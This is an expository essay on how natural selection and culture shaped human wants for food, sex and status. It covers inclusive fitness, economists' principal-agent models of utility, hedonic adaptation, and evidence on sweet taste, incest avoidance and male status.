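# Natural Selection, Culture and What People Want

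## What fitness, preferences and culture are

Biologists, economists, anthropologists and philosophers study how natural selection and culture shaped what people want, and how far those wants still lead people to leave descendants. An ordinary case includes most of what they are trying to explain. A woman of thirty-five enjoys sex with her partner, takes a contraceptive pill every day and has decided that she wants no children, although every one of her ancestors had at least one child.

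Where did her desire for sex and her wish for a life without children come from? Did the wants themselves change between her great-grandmothers and her, or only what she can do about them? If people like her get still more options, through better contraception or more money, should we expect their choices to move further away from reproduction? Answering these questions requires a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech, of which "fitness" causes the most confusion.

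### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Natural selection requires only that organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their features, those features vary, and some variants cause their bearers to leave more offspring than others do. Those variants then become more common. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) write that natural selection is the only known process, apart from deliberate manufacture, that can build something as complex and functional as an eye.

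An organism's fitness is its expected contribution to later generations, counted in offspring or in copies of its genes. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, most philosophers of biology avoid this problem by treating fitness as a probabilistic disposition. An animal can be very fit and still die childless in a storm, just as a fragile glass may never break. So the woman's lack of children does not by itself show that her traits have low fitness. To show that, one would need to know how people with those traits do on average.

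Even the average can mislead. A bird that hatches more chicks may lose all of them, because the food will not stretch, where a smaller brood would have lived. Variation matters too. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism leaves two offspring every year, and another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. But over any two years the steady line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the erratic line by 1 × 3 = 3, so the steady line pulls ahead. Brandon's definition of expected fitness therefore subtracts a correction from the average:

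A* = Σ P(Q) · Q − f(E, σ²)

Here Q is a possible number of offspring, P(Q) is its probability, E is the environment and σ² is the variance in offspring numbers. Brandon leaves the function f open because its form differs from case to case, which is one reason some philosophers doubt that this is a definition. For most purposes the average number of offspring is enough, as long as one counts over enough generations to account for offspring that die young, such as chicks that starve.

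A gene variant can also spread by making its bearer help relatives, since they carry copies of the same genes. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced "inclusive fitness" to account for this. The calculation starts with the number of offspring an individual would have had if nobody else had helped or harmed it. It then adds the effects of the individual's own behaviour on everyone's number of offspring, each weighted by relatedness. As *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) explains, relatedness measures genetic similarity and is 1 for oneself and 0 for a random member of the population. For a full sibling it is normally one half.

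Suppose the woman looks after her sister's children so often that her sister has two more than she otherwise would have had. Those two count at half weight, so the help adds 2 × ½ = 1 to the woman's inclusive fitness, as much as one child of her own. Her sister's other children add nothing, because her sister would have had them anyway. A variant that prompts this kind of help will tend to spread only if r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has and c is the number the helper gives up. Here r × b is 1, so the babysitting must reduce the woman's own number of children by less than one.

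Hamilton wrote that in species that follow his model each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters because the organism need not be attempting this. Fitness is a quantity that a biologist works out from how the bearers of a trait fare. A hungry animal can respond to the smell of food without having to keep track of its descendants. Tooby and Cosmides give a plausible account of why people mistake fitness for something organisms seek. Brains do contain some mechanisms that seek goals, by steering behaviour towards a state that the brain represents. Evolution also works through feedback, so people can confuse the two and conclude that the "goal" of evolution must be the goal of the organism.

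Philosophers disagree about whether fitness causes anything. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew hold that a trait's fitness is only a measure of evolutionary change. Others treat fitness as a disposition and think it helps to produce differences in reproduction, much as a glass's fragility helps to explain why it broke. Neither view implies that organisms pursue fitness as a goal. A person who longs for a baby, for example, would rarely accept a thousand frozen copies of her genome instead.

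### Three senses of preference

A preference, or in everyday language a "want", is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, adds that these dispositions depend on what the chooser believes and can have quite different physical causes. Within this broad definition, people use "preference" to mean a pattern of choices, a brain state that drives choice, or a goal that someone holds after thinking about it. Arguments about evolution and human wants often go wrong because they switch between these meanings.

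Economists have the strongest tradition of inferring preferences from choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states. In the simplest version, someone ranks X at least as high as Y if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the general view that preferences are only a way of redescribing behaviour. They defend the opposite view, mentalism, which holds that preferences, like electrons, are real but not directly observable.

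The behaviourist reading is attractive because anyone can check it against records of what people did. Its weakness is that choices depend on beliefs. A couple who skip contraception because a doctor has wrongly told them they are infertile have not revealed a preference for a baby. The woman's daily pill is evidence about whether she wants children only if she knows what the pill does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry, most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view.

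Neuroscientists can study the state that drives a choice more directly, and they have found that it can change without a change in enjoyment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reviews the experiments. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in rats' brains, the rats no longer showed any wish to eat, but a sweet taste still produced the normal facial signs of pleasure. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats ate intensely but showed no extra pleasure. Similarly, 15% or more of Parkinson's patients who take certain drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. They do not seem to enjoy these activities more than before, and the urges typically fade when the dose is reduced.

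Philosophers sometimes describe a considered goal as what a person would prefer after careful deliberation, when calm and fully informed, though nobody has an easy way to find out what that would be. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) gives such goals their own route to action, through reasoning. In his theory, genes specify perhaps a hundred basic rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes and pain, and emotions attach to these, but people can override them with reasoned plans. His example is someone who chooses to have no children and devotes herself to science, medicine, music or literature. Rolls thinks that the capacity to plan evolved because it often helped genes to spread, and that choices that do not help them spread are an unforeseen consequence.

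The division between basic rewards and reasoning seems broadly right, but it is probably not so clean. Rolls himself proposes that basic rewards influence the reasoning system's plans because they feel pleasant. For example, a composer who gives up family life for music still responds to sound, and most likely to applause.

The woman wants sex in all these senses, but whether she "wants to reproduce" depends on the sense. Her choices and her considered view are evidence that she does not, though she may still feel a strong pull when a friend hands her a newborn. The claim that evolution gave people a desire for babies could therefore be right about this feeling without being right about what people plan to do.

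### The ancestral environment

Whatever mechanisms produce these wants evolved under past conditions. In 1969 John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who studied how infants attach to their mothers, named those conditions the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". Tooby and Cosmides define it as a "statistical composite" of the features of past environments that affected a given trait, weighted by how often ancestors met those features and how much the features mattered for fitness. They reject the idea that it was a particular place, such as a savannah with a band of hunter-gatherers on it.

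Each trait therefore has its own ancestral environment, and the one for the eye differs from the one for language. That environment need not have been simple or stable. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that shrikes, a kind of predatory bird, are 17.6% more likely to attack kangaroo rats under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, but only in one season and only if the rats range as adult males do. A pattern this specific could still shape behaviour if it lasted long enough.

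*From computers to cultivation* (2014) points out that researchers often apply the definition loosely, treating the ancestral environment as East and Southern Africa in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Tooby and Cosmides used "Pleistocene" as a shorthand because they thought it fit nearly all human adaptations. They allowed a few exceptions, such as adults in herding peoples being able to digest milk. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, think the exceptions are more than minor, because many human genes show signs of recent selection and because people have long altered their surroundings. These are good reasons to consider dates separately for each trait, as the definition already requires.

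Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective farming communities, show how the concept is used. Adults there raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from a very early age, and the children grew up with little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this with a mechanism named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, in which close contact in the first years of life dampens later desire. In ancestral conditions, the children someone grew up with were often siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In the kibbutz, it ruled out suitable partners. They call the mechanism only "putatively" universal, and the details could turn out differently, but the explanation clearly depends on what growing up together used to indicate, not on how the avoidance affects fitness today. Sexual desire and the pill can be explained the same way, as an old response meeting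 a new condition. Biologists call this a mismatch if fitness suffers.

### Culture as a second inheritance system

People inherit culture as well as genes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built much of the theory of cultural evolution, define culture as information that individuals acquire from other members of their species and that can affect their behaviour. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists laws, gossip, technology, skills, etiquette and feeding habits as examples. Culture is an inheritance system because this information passes from person to person and can outlast any one of them. Unlike genes, which a child gets from two parents, ideas can come from a teacher or a stranger, and people can blend what they learn from several sources.

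A difference between groups counts as transmitted culture only if people learned it from one another. If people in a cold valley eat more than people on a warm coast simply because cold makes them hungry, evolutionary psychologists call the difference "evoked culture". Only transmitted culture is an inheritance system. Learning from one's own experience isn't enough either. A child who burns her hand on a stove has learned something, but that knowledge becomes culture only when she passes it on, for example by warning her brother.

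People inherit both genes and culture, and there is no good way to say which of the two produced a single want in a single person. For example, a man raised on a kibbutz may feel no desire for the women he grew up with. Collective child-rearing was a cultural invention, but if the Westermarck account is right, his response to it came from an evolved mechanism, and his indifference required both. Even if he learned to see the women as sisters, natural selection still played a part, because it also shaped the mechanisms people learn with, as *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021) argues. Culture in turn affects which genes spread.

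Differences between people and changes over time need a separate explanation from the trait itself. If the man's cousin grew up in a city apartment and married the girl next door, their upbringing may well explain why one felt desire and the other did not. If one adult can drink milk comfortably and another cannot, the reason is often a gene variant. If a woman uses contraception that her grandmother never had, the explanation is probably technology and culture, because gene frequencies have had very little time to change in two generations. But culture can explain most of the difference between the woman and her grandmother without explaining much about why either of them enjoyed sex.

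### Three research traditions

Three groups of researchers study these questions. Evolutionary psychologists, among them Tooby and Cosmides, try to identify the mental mechanisms that past selection built and to explain present behaviour as the response of those mechanisms to present inputs. Human behavioural ecologists, whose field goes back to a 1979 volume by Napoleon Chagnon and William Irons, study how well people's behaviour serves their fitness in the conditions they live in. Researchers in cultural evolution, or dual inheritance theory, follow Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book in modelling how socially learned information spreads and interacts with genes.

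The sharpest disagreement is between the first two. Tooby and Cosmides accept that documenting a match between behaviour and present fitness can be worthwhile, but they think the match then needs an explanation, which only past selection can provide. Austin Hughes had written in 1987 that appeals to past advantages were "very weak methodologically" as explanations of present behaviour. Both sides have a point. Present selection cannot have built a mechanism that already exists, but a story about the past is easy to make up if nobody checks it against evidence.

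To explain why the woman takes the pill, an evolutionary psychologist would probably start with sexual desire and the cues that trigger it. A behavioural ecologist would ask whether small families, or help to relatives, increase fitness over later generations. Someone from the third tradition would ask from whom she learned that a life without children was good.

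## Why selection would build wants for food, sex and status and not for descendants

People want food, sex and status for their own sake, and as Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, they readily give up expected children to have more of other things. Reproduction decides which traits spread, so one might instead expect selection to have given people a single desire, for descendants. Someone with only that desire would eat just to stay alive long enough to have children, and would value sex and status only as means to having them.

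Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that someone who fully understood the causes and probabilities in her world would leave the most descendants if she wanted only descendants. So wants for food and sex must make up for something that people do not understand. Economists have the most detailed account of what people fail to understand, and they use the same approach to explain patience and attitudes to risk.

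### Selection as principal, the individual as agent

In 1994 the economist Ken Binmore compared natural selection and the individual to a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The owner of a firm cannot watch everything the manager does and knows far less about the daily business, so the owner ties the manager's pay to profit and leaves the decisions to her. In Binmore's comparison, selection corresponds to the owner, the individual to the manager, and pleasure and pain to the manager's pay.

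Something like information builds up as some inherited wants spread and others die out. Suppose that, over thousands of generations, people who got bored with eating the same food had more surviving children. Their descendants will want a varied diet, even though none of them could have worked out from a single life what variety does for health.

Selection cannot build in knowledge of things that change quickly, such as where the fruit is ripe this week. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine a forager who divides her time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. The chance of finding each food in each place changes too fast for selection to fix her whole routine, but she can observe these chances. She therefore does best with an inborn liking for each food that reflects what it contributes to reproduction, plus the ability to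 find out where the food is. If the chances had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the routine, and she would not need to want anything.

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that selection would build likings rather than a large set of fixed rules because far fewer likings are needed. A rule for every pair of N foods requires N(N − 1)/2 rules, which is 45 for ten foods and 4,950 for a hundred. A liking for each food requires only N values and some way to compare them. Robson also likens wants to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not calculate to the end of the game, so it scored positions by the pieces left on the board and how they stood. Players who keep their queens tend to win, even though having a queen is not the aim of chess.

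### Why people cannot learn it from their own children

Someone whose only want was to have children would find it hard to learn by trial and error how to live. She could try different ways of living and stay with whichever produced the most children, but she would have very few children on which to base the comparison.

Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options. Option A gives one child with probability 1/3 and two children with probability 2/3, so it averages 5/3. Option B reverses the odds and averages 4/3. A person who does not know this tries each option once and then commits to the one that gave more children, tossing a coin if they tied:

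- A gives two children and B gives one with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and she rightly keeps A.
- B gives two and A gives one with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and she wrongly keeps B.
- They tie with probability 4/9, and the coin picks A half the time.

The probability that she ends up with A is therefore 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. Leaving aside the trials themselves, she averages 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 children, or about 1.56. Someone born preferring A always chooses it and averages 5/3, or about 1.67.

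This small difference compounds. Each generation, the line with the inborn preference grows by a factor of 15/14, or about 7%, relative to the line that experiments. If the two lines start out equal, the first is about twice as large after ten generations and roughly 990 times as large after a hundred, which is about 2,500 years.

This depends on A staying the better option. If the odds swap, the person born preferring A averages only 4/3, while the one who tries both still averages 14/9. With these numbers, a wrong inborn preference loses more than a right one gains, so the inborn preference wins in the long run only if A is better in more than about 69% of generations. We should therefore expect people to be born wanting things that helped reproduction fairly consistently, such as energy-rich food, and to learn about things whose effect on reproduction varied.

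Learning works much better when feedback is frequent. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits, small European songbirds, chose between two options with unknown chances of a reward. The birds gave up some reward early on to learn which option was better, and came within 5% of the best possible total. They could do this because they already wanted the reward and had many trials. A bird that cared only about its number of surviving chicks would have had almost no feedback to learn from.

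The same reasoning applies to sex. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a successful birth, and the chance varies with health and age. The birth also comes nine months later, so a person might never discover the connection for herself. She does not need to discover it if she desires sex.

### Wants make up for gaps in understanding

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a want should make up only for the part of an act's reproductive value that the person's own understanding misses, so an act that contributes more to reproduction need not be more enjoyable. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, for example, does not need a separate desire for courtship, however much courtship matters for reproduction.

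In their model, a person accepts or rejects an opportunity, such as a meal that is risky to get. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p if she accepts and q if she rejects, and she has an impression of each. Success is worth 1 to her, and she may also get some enjoyment y from the meal itself. She accepts if

y + (her estimate of p) > (her estimate of q).

The best value of y is zero if her estimates are right on average in close decisions. If they are wrong on average, y should correct the error in those decisions, because a slight change in enjoyment affects no others.

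In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the person judges it perfectly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but her impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1, so on average she thinks going without the meal is safer than it is. The best value of y is 1/3, which raises her success rate from 50% without any enjoyment to about 52.5%.

Better knowledge can make someone worse at reproducing if an old want stays at full strength. Suppose she learns the true value of q. If selection had time to adjust her enjoyment to this, the enjoyment would fall to zero and she would succeed about 55.6% of the time. But if it stays at 1/3, she accepts whenever 1/3 + p > 1/3, which is practically always, even when the meal will almost certainly kill her. Her success rate then falls back to 50%. Samuelson and Swinkels do not work through this case, but the result follows from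 their numbers.

So the model predicts that as people come to understand more, their wants for particular acts should usually weaken over many generations. Over a few generations, those wants should stay the same, which leaves them stronger than people now need. Samuelson and Swinkels also construct an exception, in which the better-informed person needs such a want and the worse-informed one does not. This can happen because close decisions can go wrong in either direction, however much someone knows on average.

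People need not simply add the want to their estimate and act on the total, though the second prediction assumes that they do. Someone who knows that the shops will be open all winter can decide not to put on 20 pounds of fat in the autumn, which is one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples of a want to resist. Samuelson and Swinkels would give more weight to a pregnant woman's cravings and aversions, since these may reflect something about the foetus that she does not know. Understanding can also help people satisfy a want without the result it used to have, as when they use contraception to have sex without conceiving.

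The idea that wants fill gaps helps explain why many people are afraid of snakes and few are afraid of mushrooms, although both can kill. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite one time in a thousand, and that eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in a thousand and otherwise makes people very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but someone who eats it will almost certainly get sick, realise the mistake and stop. Someone who crosses the swamp gets no warning before the fatal bite. A fear that persists despite safe experiences is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

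Temptation may work in a similar way. Cashews are harder to resist in a bowl on the table than in the cupboard. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors had fairly good information about whether a hunt was worthwhile, but poor information about whether a famine was coming. They would therefore have done best if they relied mostly on their own judgement about hunting, but felt a strong pull to eat whatever was in front of them. If this is right, people could have had trouble with self-control in the ancestral environment too, so such trouble does not by itself show that the cause is an old want in a new environment.

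Status is the hardest of the three wants to explain. Robson proposes that high standing was an indirect sign of fitness, and that this could be why people now want luxuries their ancestors never saw. But he also reports a model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite in which people want to be richer than others only because it gets them a better marriage partner. In that case, people who understand what status gets them need no separate want for it. Robson considered the question unsettled in 2001. I would not infer from the model alone that people have an inborn desire for rank.

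### Why satisfaction adapts to circumstances

So far we have treated wants as fixed, but people get used to things. A pay rise that delighted someone in January may feel ordinary by June. Economists have an explanation that starts from the limits of perception.

Robson compares the problem to setting the range on a voltmeter. If the range is too high, the needle barely moves, and if it is too low, it jumps to the top. Feelings of satisfaction come from physical activity in the brain, so they too have a limited range and cannot register very small differences.

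1. Imagine a forager who compares two fruit trees and can feel only "good" or "poor" about each, depending on whether its yield is above some cut-off. If the trees fall on different sides of the cut-off, she picks the better one. If they fall on the same side, she has to guess and is wrong half the time.

2. Let ξ be the share of trees below the cut-off. Her chance of picking the worse tree is ½ξ² + ½(1 − ξ)². If only one tree in ten is below the cut-off, this is 41%. It is lowest, at 25%, when half the trees are below. So the cut-off should be at the median of the trees that she actually meets.

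3. If she can feel more grades of satisfaction, she needs more cut-offs, and they should divide the trees into equally common groups. With N cut-offs the chance of error is 1/(2(N + 1)), so nine of them reduce it to 5%.

4. Now she moves to a valley where the worst tree is better than the best tree in the old one. Every tree is above all nine cut-offs and feels equally wonderful, so she is back to guessing. To choose well, she needs the cut-offs to move up. Once they have, a tree that would once have delighted her feels average.

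This requires no elaborate calculation. In Robson and Robalino's version, each time an outcome falls between two cut-offs, both move slightly towards each other. When they simulated a permanent improvement in conditions under this rule, average satisfaction rose sharply and then returned to its starting level.

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, reach a similar result with two assumptions. Happiness has a highest and a lowest possible level, and people cannot tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Without those limits, selection could make happiness rise extremely steeply with every extra fruit, so that people would notice small differences. With the limits, selection does best to make happiness rise steeply only around a reference point close to what the person can expect to achieve. Her own past results and her neighbours'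 results are evidence of what she can expect, so both move the reference point. She therefore gets used to her successes and compares herself with her neighbours. This could explain part of people's concern with status even if rank itself brought no reproductive advantage.

People do not expect their satisfaction to adapt. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and in Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, but that the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be considerably happier. Schkade and Kahneman regard this as an illusion that can lead to bad decisions. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, offer an evolutionary explanation. Someone who expected her satisfaction to adapt might not make an investment that would benefit her later. She may reproduce more if she overestimates how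 happy the investment will make her, and then adapts once she has made it.

There is better evidence for adaptation than for the idea that selection led people to mispredict their own happiness. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz recorded neurons in monkeys that were offered pairs of rewards. Many of the neurons responded more to the better reward in each pair, so the same reward could produce a strong response in one pair and a weak one in another. That is close to what the perception argument predicts. But a neuron's response is not the same as reported happiness, and Robson and Robalino are more tentative about happiness than about choice. Robson and Samuelson's model shows that such misprediction could be useful, but not that selection produced it.

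If these models are roughly right, how satisfied someone feels is a poor measure of how well she is doing by any fixed standard, including reproduction. The feeling helps her choose among the options she has.

### Does the model assume what it should explain?

Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* raises a serious objection to Robson's earlier models. In one of them, individuals alternate between two options, keep a running total of the satisfaction from each and settle on the one with the higher total once the gap is large enough. This assumes they already feel satisfaction and have a good memory. Vromen considers a simpler creature that stays with an option if the last result was good enough and otherwise switches. It can have the same likings as Robson's individuals and still switch back and forth forever. Vromen concludes that Robson has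 explained why reasoning is useful but has assumed that the wants already exist.

Vromen also sees no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with automata that had a fixed response to everything, and no reason why such automata would need a separate rule for each pair of foods. The second point considerably weakens the argument that automata would need too many rules.

I think Vromen is right about how wants began but that much of the model still holds. The A/B example does not require sophisticated reasoning, because the person born preferring A only has to choose it. The great tits suggest that a small brain can learn quite well from rewards. Robson also agrees that wants came before advanced reasoning. The chemistry of reward is very old. Fruit flies and sea snails have dopamine, and Robson and Robalino cite work that traces opioid receptors, which are involved in pleasure, back at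 least 450 million years.

This suggests a simpler answer to the original puzzle. Animals had rewards for things like food long before any could think about descendants, so a desire for descendants alone was probably never available for selection to favour. If so, the principal–agent model mainly explains why the older wants remained useful after people learned to reason.

### Carrying out adaptations or maximising fitness

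Vromen prefers the view from evolutionary psychology that people have many specialised mechanisms for tasks such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators, rather than a fixed set of wants and a general ability to reason about them. Each mechanism responds to particular cues and can produce a new desire as well as a new belief.

Tooby and Cosmides, and the anthropologist Donald Symons, conclude more generally that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. A mechanism responds to its cues whether or not doing so still leads to more descendants, as happened with the children raised together on kibbutzim. Someone who carries out her adaptations may look just like someone who is trying to maximise her fitness, but only while the cues mean what they used to.

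Human behavioural ecologists reply that adaptations can be flexible, and that flexible behaviour can track fitness across a wide range of conditions. Robson and Robalino give the example of North American red squirrels, which brought forward their first births by an average of 18 days when spruce cones became more plentiful. They also show mathematically that a type able to recognise which of two environments it is in, and respond appropriately, will outgrow any type that always does the same thing.

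The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The squirrels are also carrying out an adaptation, one that adjusts breeding to the food supply. Selection can favour this flexibility because squirrels have lived through good and bad cone years many times. It cannot have favoured a response to conditions that no ancestor met, although an old response may happen to work there. People may also reason their way to a new response, but it will serve whatever they want, which may or may not be more descendants.

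## How closely human preferences match what raised fitness in the past

To show that a want helped people reproduce in the past, researchers need observations that would probably have come out differently if it had not. A good reason why selection would have favoured the want is not evidence that it did, because someone may be able to find an equally good reason for the opposite want. The energy in ripe fruit seems to explain why people like sweet food, but if people hated it, someone could have pointed to tooth decay or to the wasps around fallen plums.

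### What would count as evidence

Such observations come mainly from four places:

- Comparisons across species. If animals like sugar because it feeds them, species that stop eating plants should tend to lose the liking, and species that take up nectar should tend to acquire it.
- Reproduction in small-scale societies. Where people have no modern contraception, those who get more of what they want should have more surviving children.
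- Responses to cues. A want should follow signs that were informative in the ancestral environment, even when people know that the signs are misleading now.
- Predictions made in advance. If nausea in pregnancy protects the foetus from toxins, for example, it should peak while the organs are forming and put women off the foods most likely to carry toxins. A mere side effect of hormones need not single out those foods.

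None of this evidence is conclusive. Species differ in many ways besides the one a researcher is studying. Foragers today have their own history and often live on land that farmers did not want, so they are an imperfect guide to foragers 50,000 years ago. Psychologists tend to recruit whoever is nearby, usually students in rich countries, and those students may all respond in the same way because they learned to.

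Critics of evolutionary psychology also object that nobody knows enough about past conditions to say what would have been useful then. How much this matters depends on the preference being explained. We can safely assume that our ancestors ate plants and meat, that women got pregnant and that babies stayed near their mothers. Explaining sweet taste or incest avoidance takes little more than that, but explaining patience requires knowing how many people died in a typical year and how often disasters struck, which is much harder to find out.

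### Sweet taste

Most mammals taste sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Cats eat meat and take no interest in sugar, although they respond normally to bitter and sour tastes. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found that the cat's gene for T1R2 is missing 247 letters of DNA, which makes the rest of the gene unreadable. They found no trace of T1R2 in cats' taste buds, and they found the same deletion in six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah.

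The deletion is the same in all of them, so the gene probably broke only once, in a common ancestor, and one event could be a coincidence. Biologists had suggested that diet explained such losses in mammals generally, but nobody had formally tested this until Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) searched the genomes of more than 1,500 vertebrate species for *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*. Among mammals, they found 17 separate losses of T1R2 on carnivorous branches, 6 on herbivorous ones and 2 on omnivorous ones. The gene was missing in 63 of 117 carnivorous species, and carnivores were significantly more likely than herbivores to lose it.

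*A Matter of Taste* notes two exceptions, the Canadian otter and the ferret, which eat meat but have an intact sweet receptor gene. *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* lists three other otter species in which the receptor is broken. This is roughly what one would expect if selection merely stops removing broken copies of a gene once a species no longer needs it, because an unneeded gene can survive for a long time by luck. It is less clear whether the loss of the receptor or the meat diet came first. Li and colleagues think that losing the receptor may have helped make cats carnivores, since an animal that cannot taste sugar has less reason to eat fruit.

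Birds lack T1R2 too, probably because a dinosaur ancestor lost it, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar. In *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014) worked out how they taste it by putting bird taste receptors into cells in a dish and adding various substances. The savoury receptor of chickens and of swifts, the closest relatives of hummingbirds, responded to amino acids but not to sugar, while the hummingbird version responded strongly to sugar.

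Baldwin and colleagues then gave hummingbirds a choice of drinks. The captive birds, only three or four in number, drank erythritol as readily as table sugar, although it activates their receptor but has no food value. They showed little interest in aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but does not activate the hummingbird receptor. They abandoned plain water within about a quarter of a second, long before digestion could have affected their choice. Wild hummingbirds in California made similar choices. So hummingbirds want the taste itself, and because that taste nearly always comes with energy in nature, sweetness is a clear example of a proxy.

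*Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* (Cockburn, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed the receptors of extinct ancestors and found that hummingbirds acquired their sugar-sensing receptor at least 22 million years ago, after they had separated from swifts. Songbirds acquired one independently, through changes to different parts of the same pair of proteins. The birds' diets probably had something to do with both changes.

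For humans the evidence is less direct. We have kept the receptor, and Hadza foragers living in the bush in Tanzania get about 11–15% of their calories from honey and bee larvae, according to *Oral health in transition*. That fits the explanation, but the Hadza are only one present-day population.

*From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* argues more broadly that uncertain food supplies led people to evolve a liking for anything rich in energy. This is plausible, but an evolved liking is harder to distinguish here from a learned one. In *Individual variability in preference for energy-dense foods*, Potter, Griggs and colleagues (2017) tested 110 children aged 3 to 14 at a science centre in Bristol and found that they preferred energy-dense snacks. The preference was modest, at about 0.37 standard deviations, and the children may have learned it over years of eating snacks. How strongly a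 child preferred these snacks did not predict the child's weight for age and height, so the liking is at most one of several causes of overeating.

### Sexual indifference to childhood companions

Children who grew up together on kibbutzim rarely married each other, but nobody was pressing them to. In Taiwan, parents often arranged such marriages. Until well into the twentieth century, some families adopted a baby girl and raised her with the son she was to marry. Anthropologists call this a "minor marriage", as opposed to a "major marriage", in which the bride joined the family as an adult.

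In *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995), the anthropologist Arthur Wolf used household registers covering some 14,000 women to compare minor marriages, in which a family adopted a girl and raised her to marry their son, with major marriages, in which the bride joined the family as an adult. Women in minor marriages had around a third fewer children and were considerably more likely to divorce. Poverty could explain part of this, since minor marriages were cheap and had low prestige, and families sometimes treated adopted daughters badly. But Wolf found the largest effect among girls who had arrived before they were about three, which poverty does not easily explain. These couples also can't have learned a taboo against marrying each other, because everyone expected them to marry.

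The kibbutz evidence has weakened somewhat. In a 2009 study, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Many remembered being attracted to someone in their group, and few described aversion. Shor and Simchai think the closeness of the group discouraged such relationships. If so, the marriage records make growing up together seem to dampen desire more than it does.

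Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tested the cues more directly in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). They reasoned that an older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling, whereas a younger child has to rely on how long the two have lived together. They asked about 600 people a series of questions, including how much they helped their siblings and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them.

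Both answers followed the predicted pattern. Years of living together predicted how younger siblings felt about an older brother or sister, but made little difference for older siblings who had seen their mother with the baby. The cues also seemed to work when they contradicted people's beliefs about who was related to whom, as can happen in families with adopted children or stepchildren.

The participants were mostly American students, and their disgust at imagined situations may not predict their behaviour. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone would teach children such a specific pattern. The benefit of avoiding incest is also well understood, because the children of close relatives more often inherit two harmful copies of a gene. This aversion is therefore one of the best-supported preferences in evolutionary psychology, especially in the evidence on cues and on predictions made in advance.

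### Status

Researchers have collected more data on how status relates to reproduction than they have for most other things people want. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured status by physical size or strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproduction by measures such as the number of wives, births or surviving children.

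The overall correlation between men's status and their reproductive outcomes was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Status therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation among men in reproductive outcomes (0.19 squared). That is a small effect in one generation, but selection can act on a small advantage if it lasts over generations.

The correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was about the same among foragers (0.18), people who grow food in small gardens (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). It was higher among herders (0.29), but that figure came from only 15 results, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. So even if our ancestors were as egalitarian as many recent foragers, these results do not suggest that status made little difference until farming allowed some men to become rich. *Polygyny without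 wealth* describes a similar case among the BaYaka, Central African foragers with little property. Men whom others chose more often in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives, and men with several wives had more living children for their age.

The averages combine some very different results. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not, although the two Amazonian peoples lived in rather similar ways. Status was also more closely related to how many children men had than to whether the children survived. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a link between status and lower child mortality only in societies that allowed several wives, where the correlation was just 0.08.

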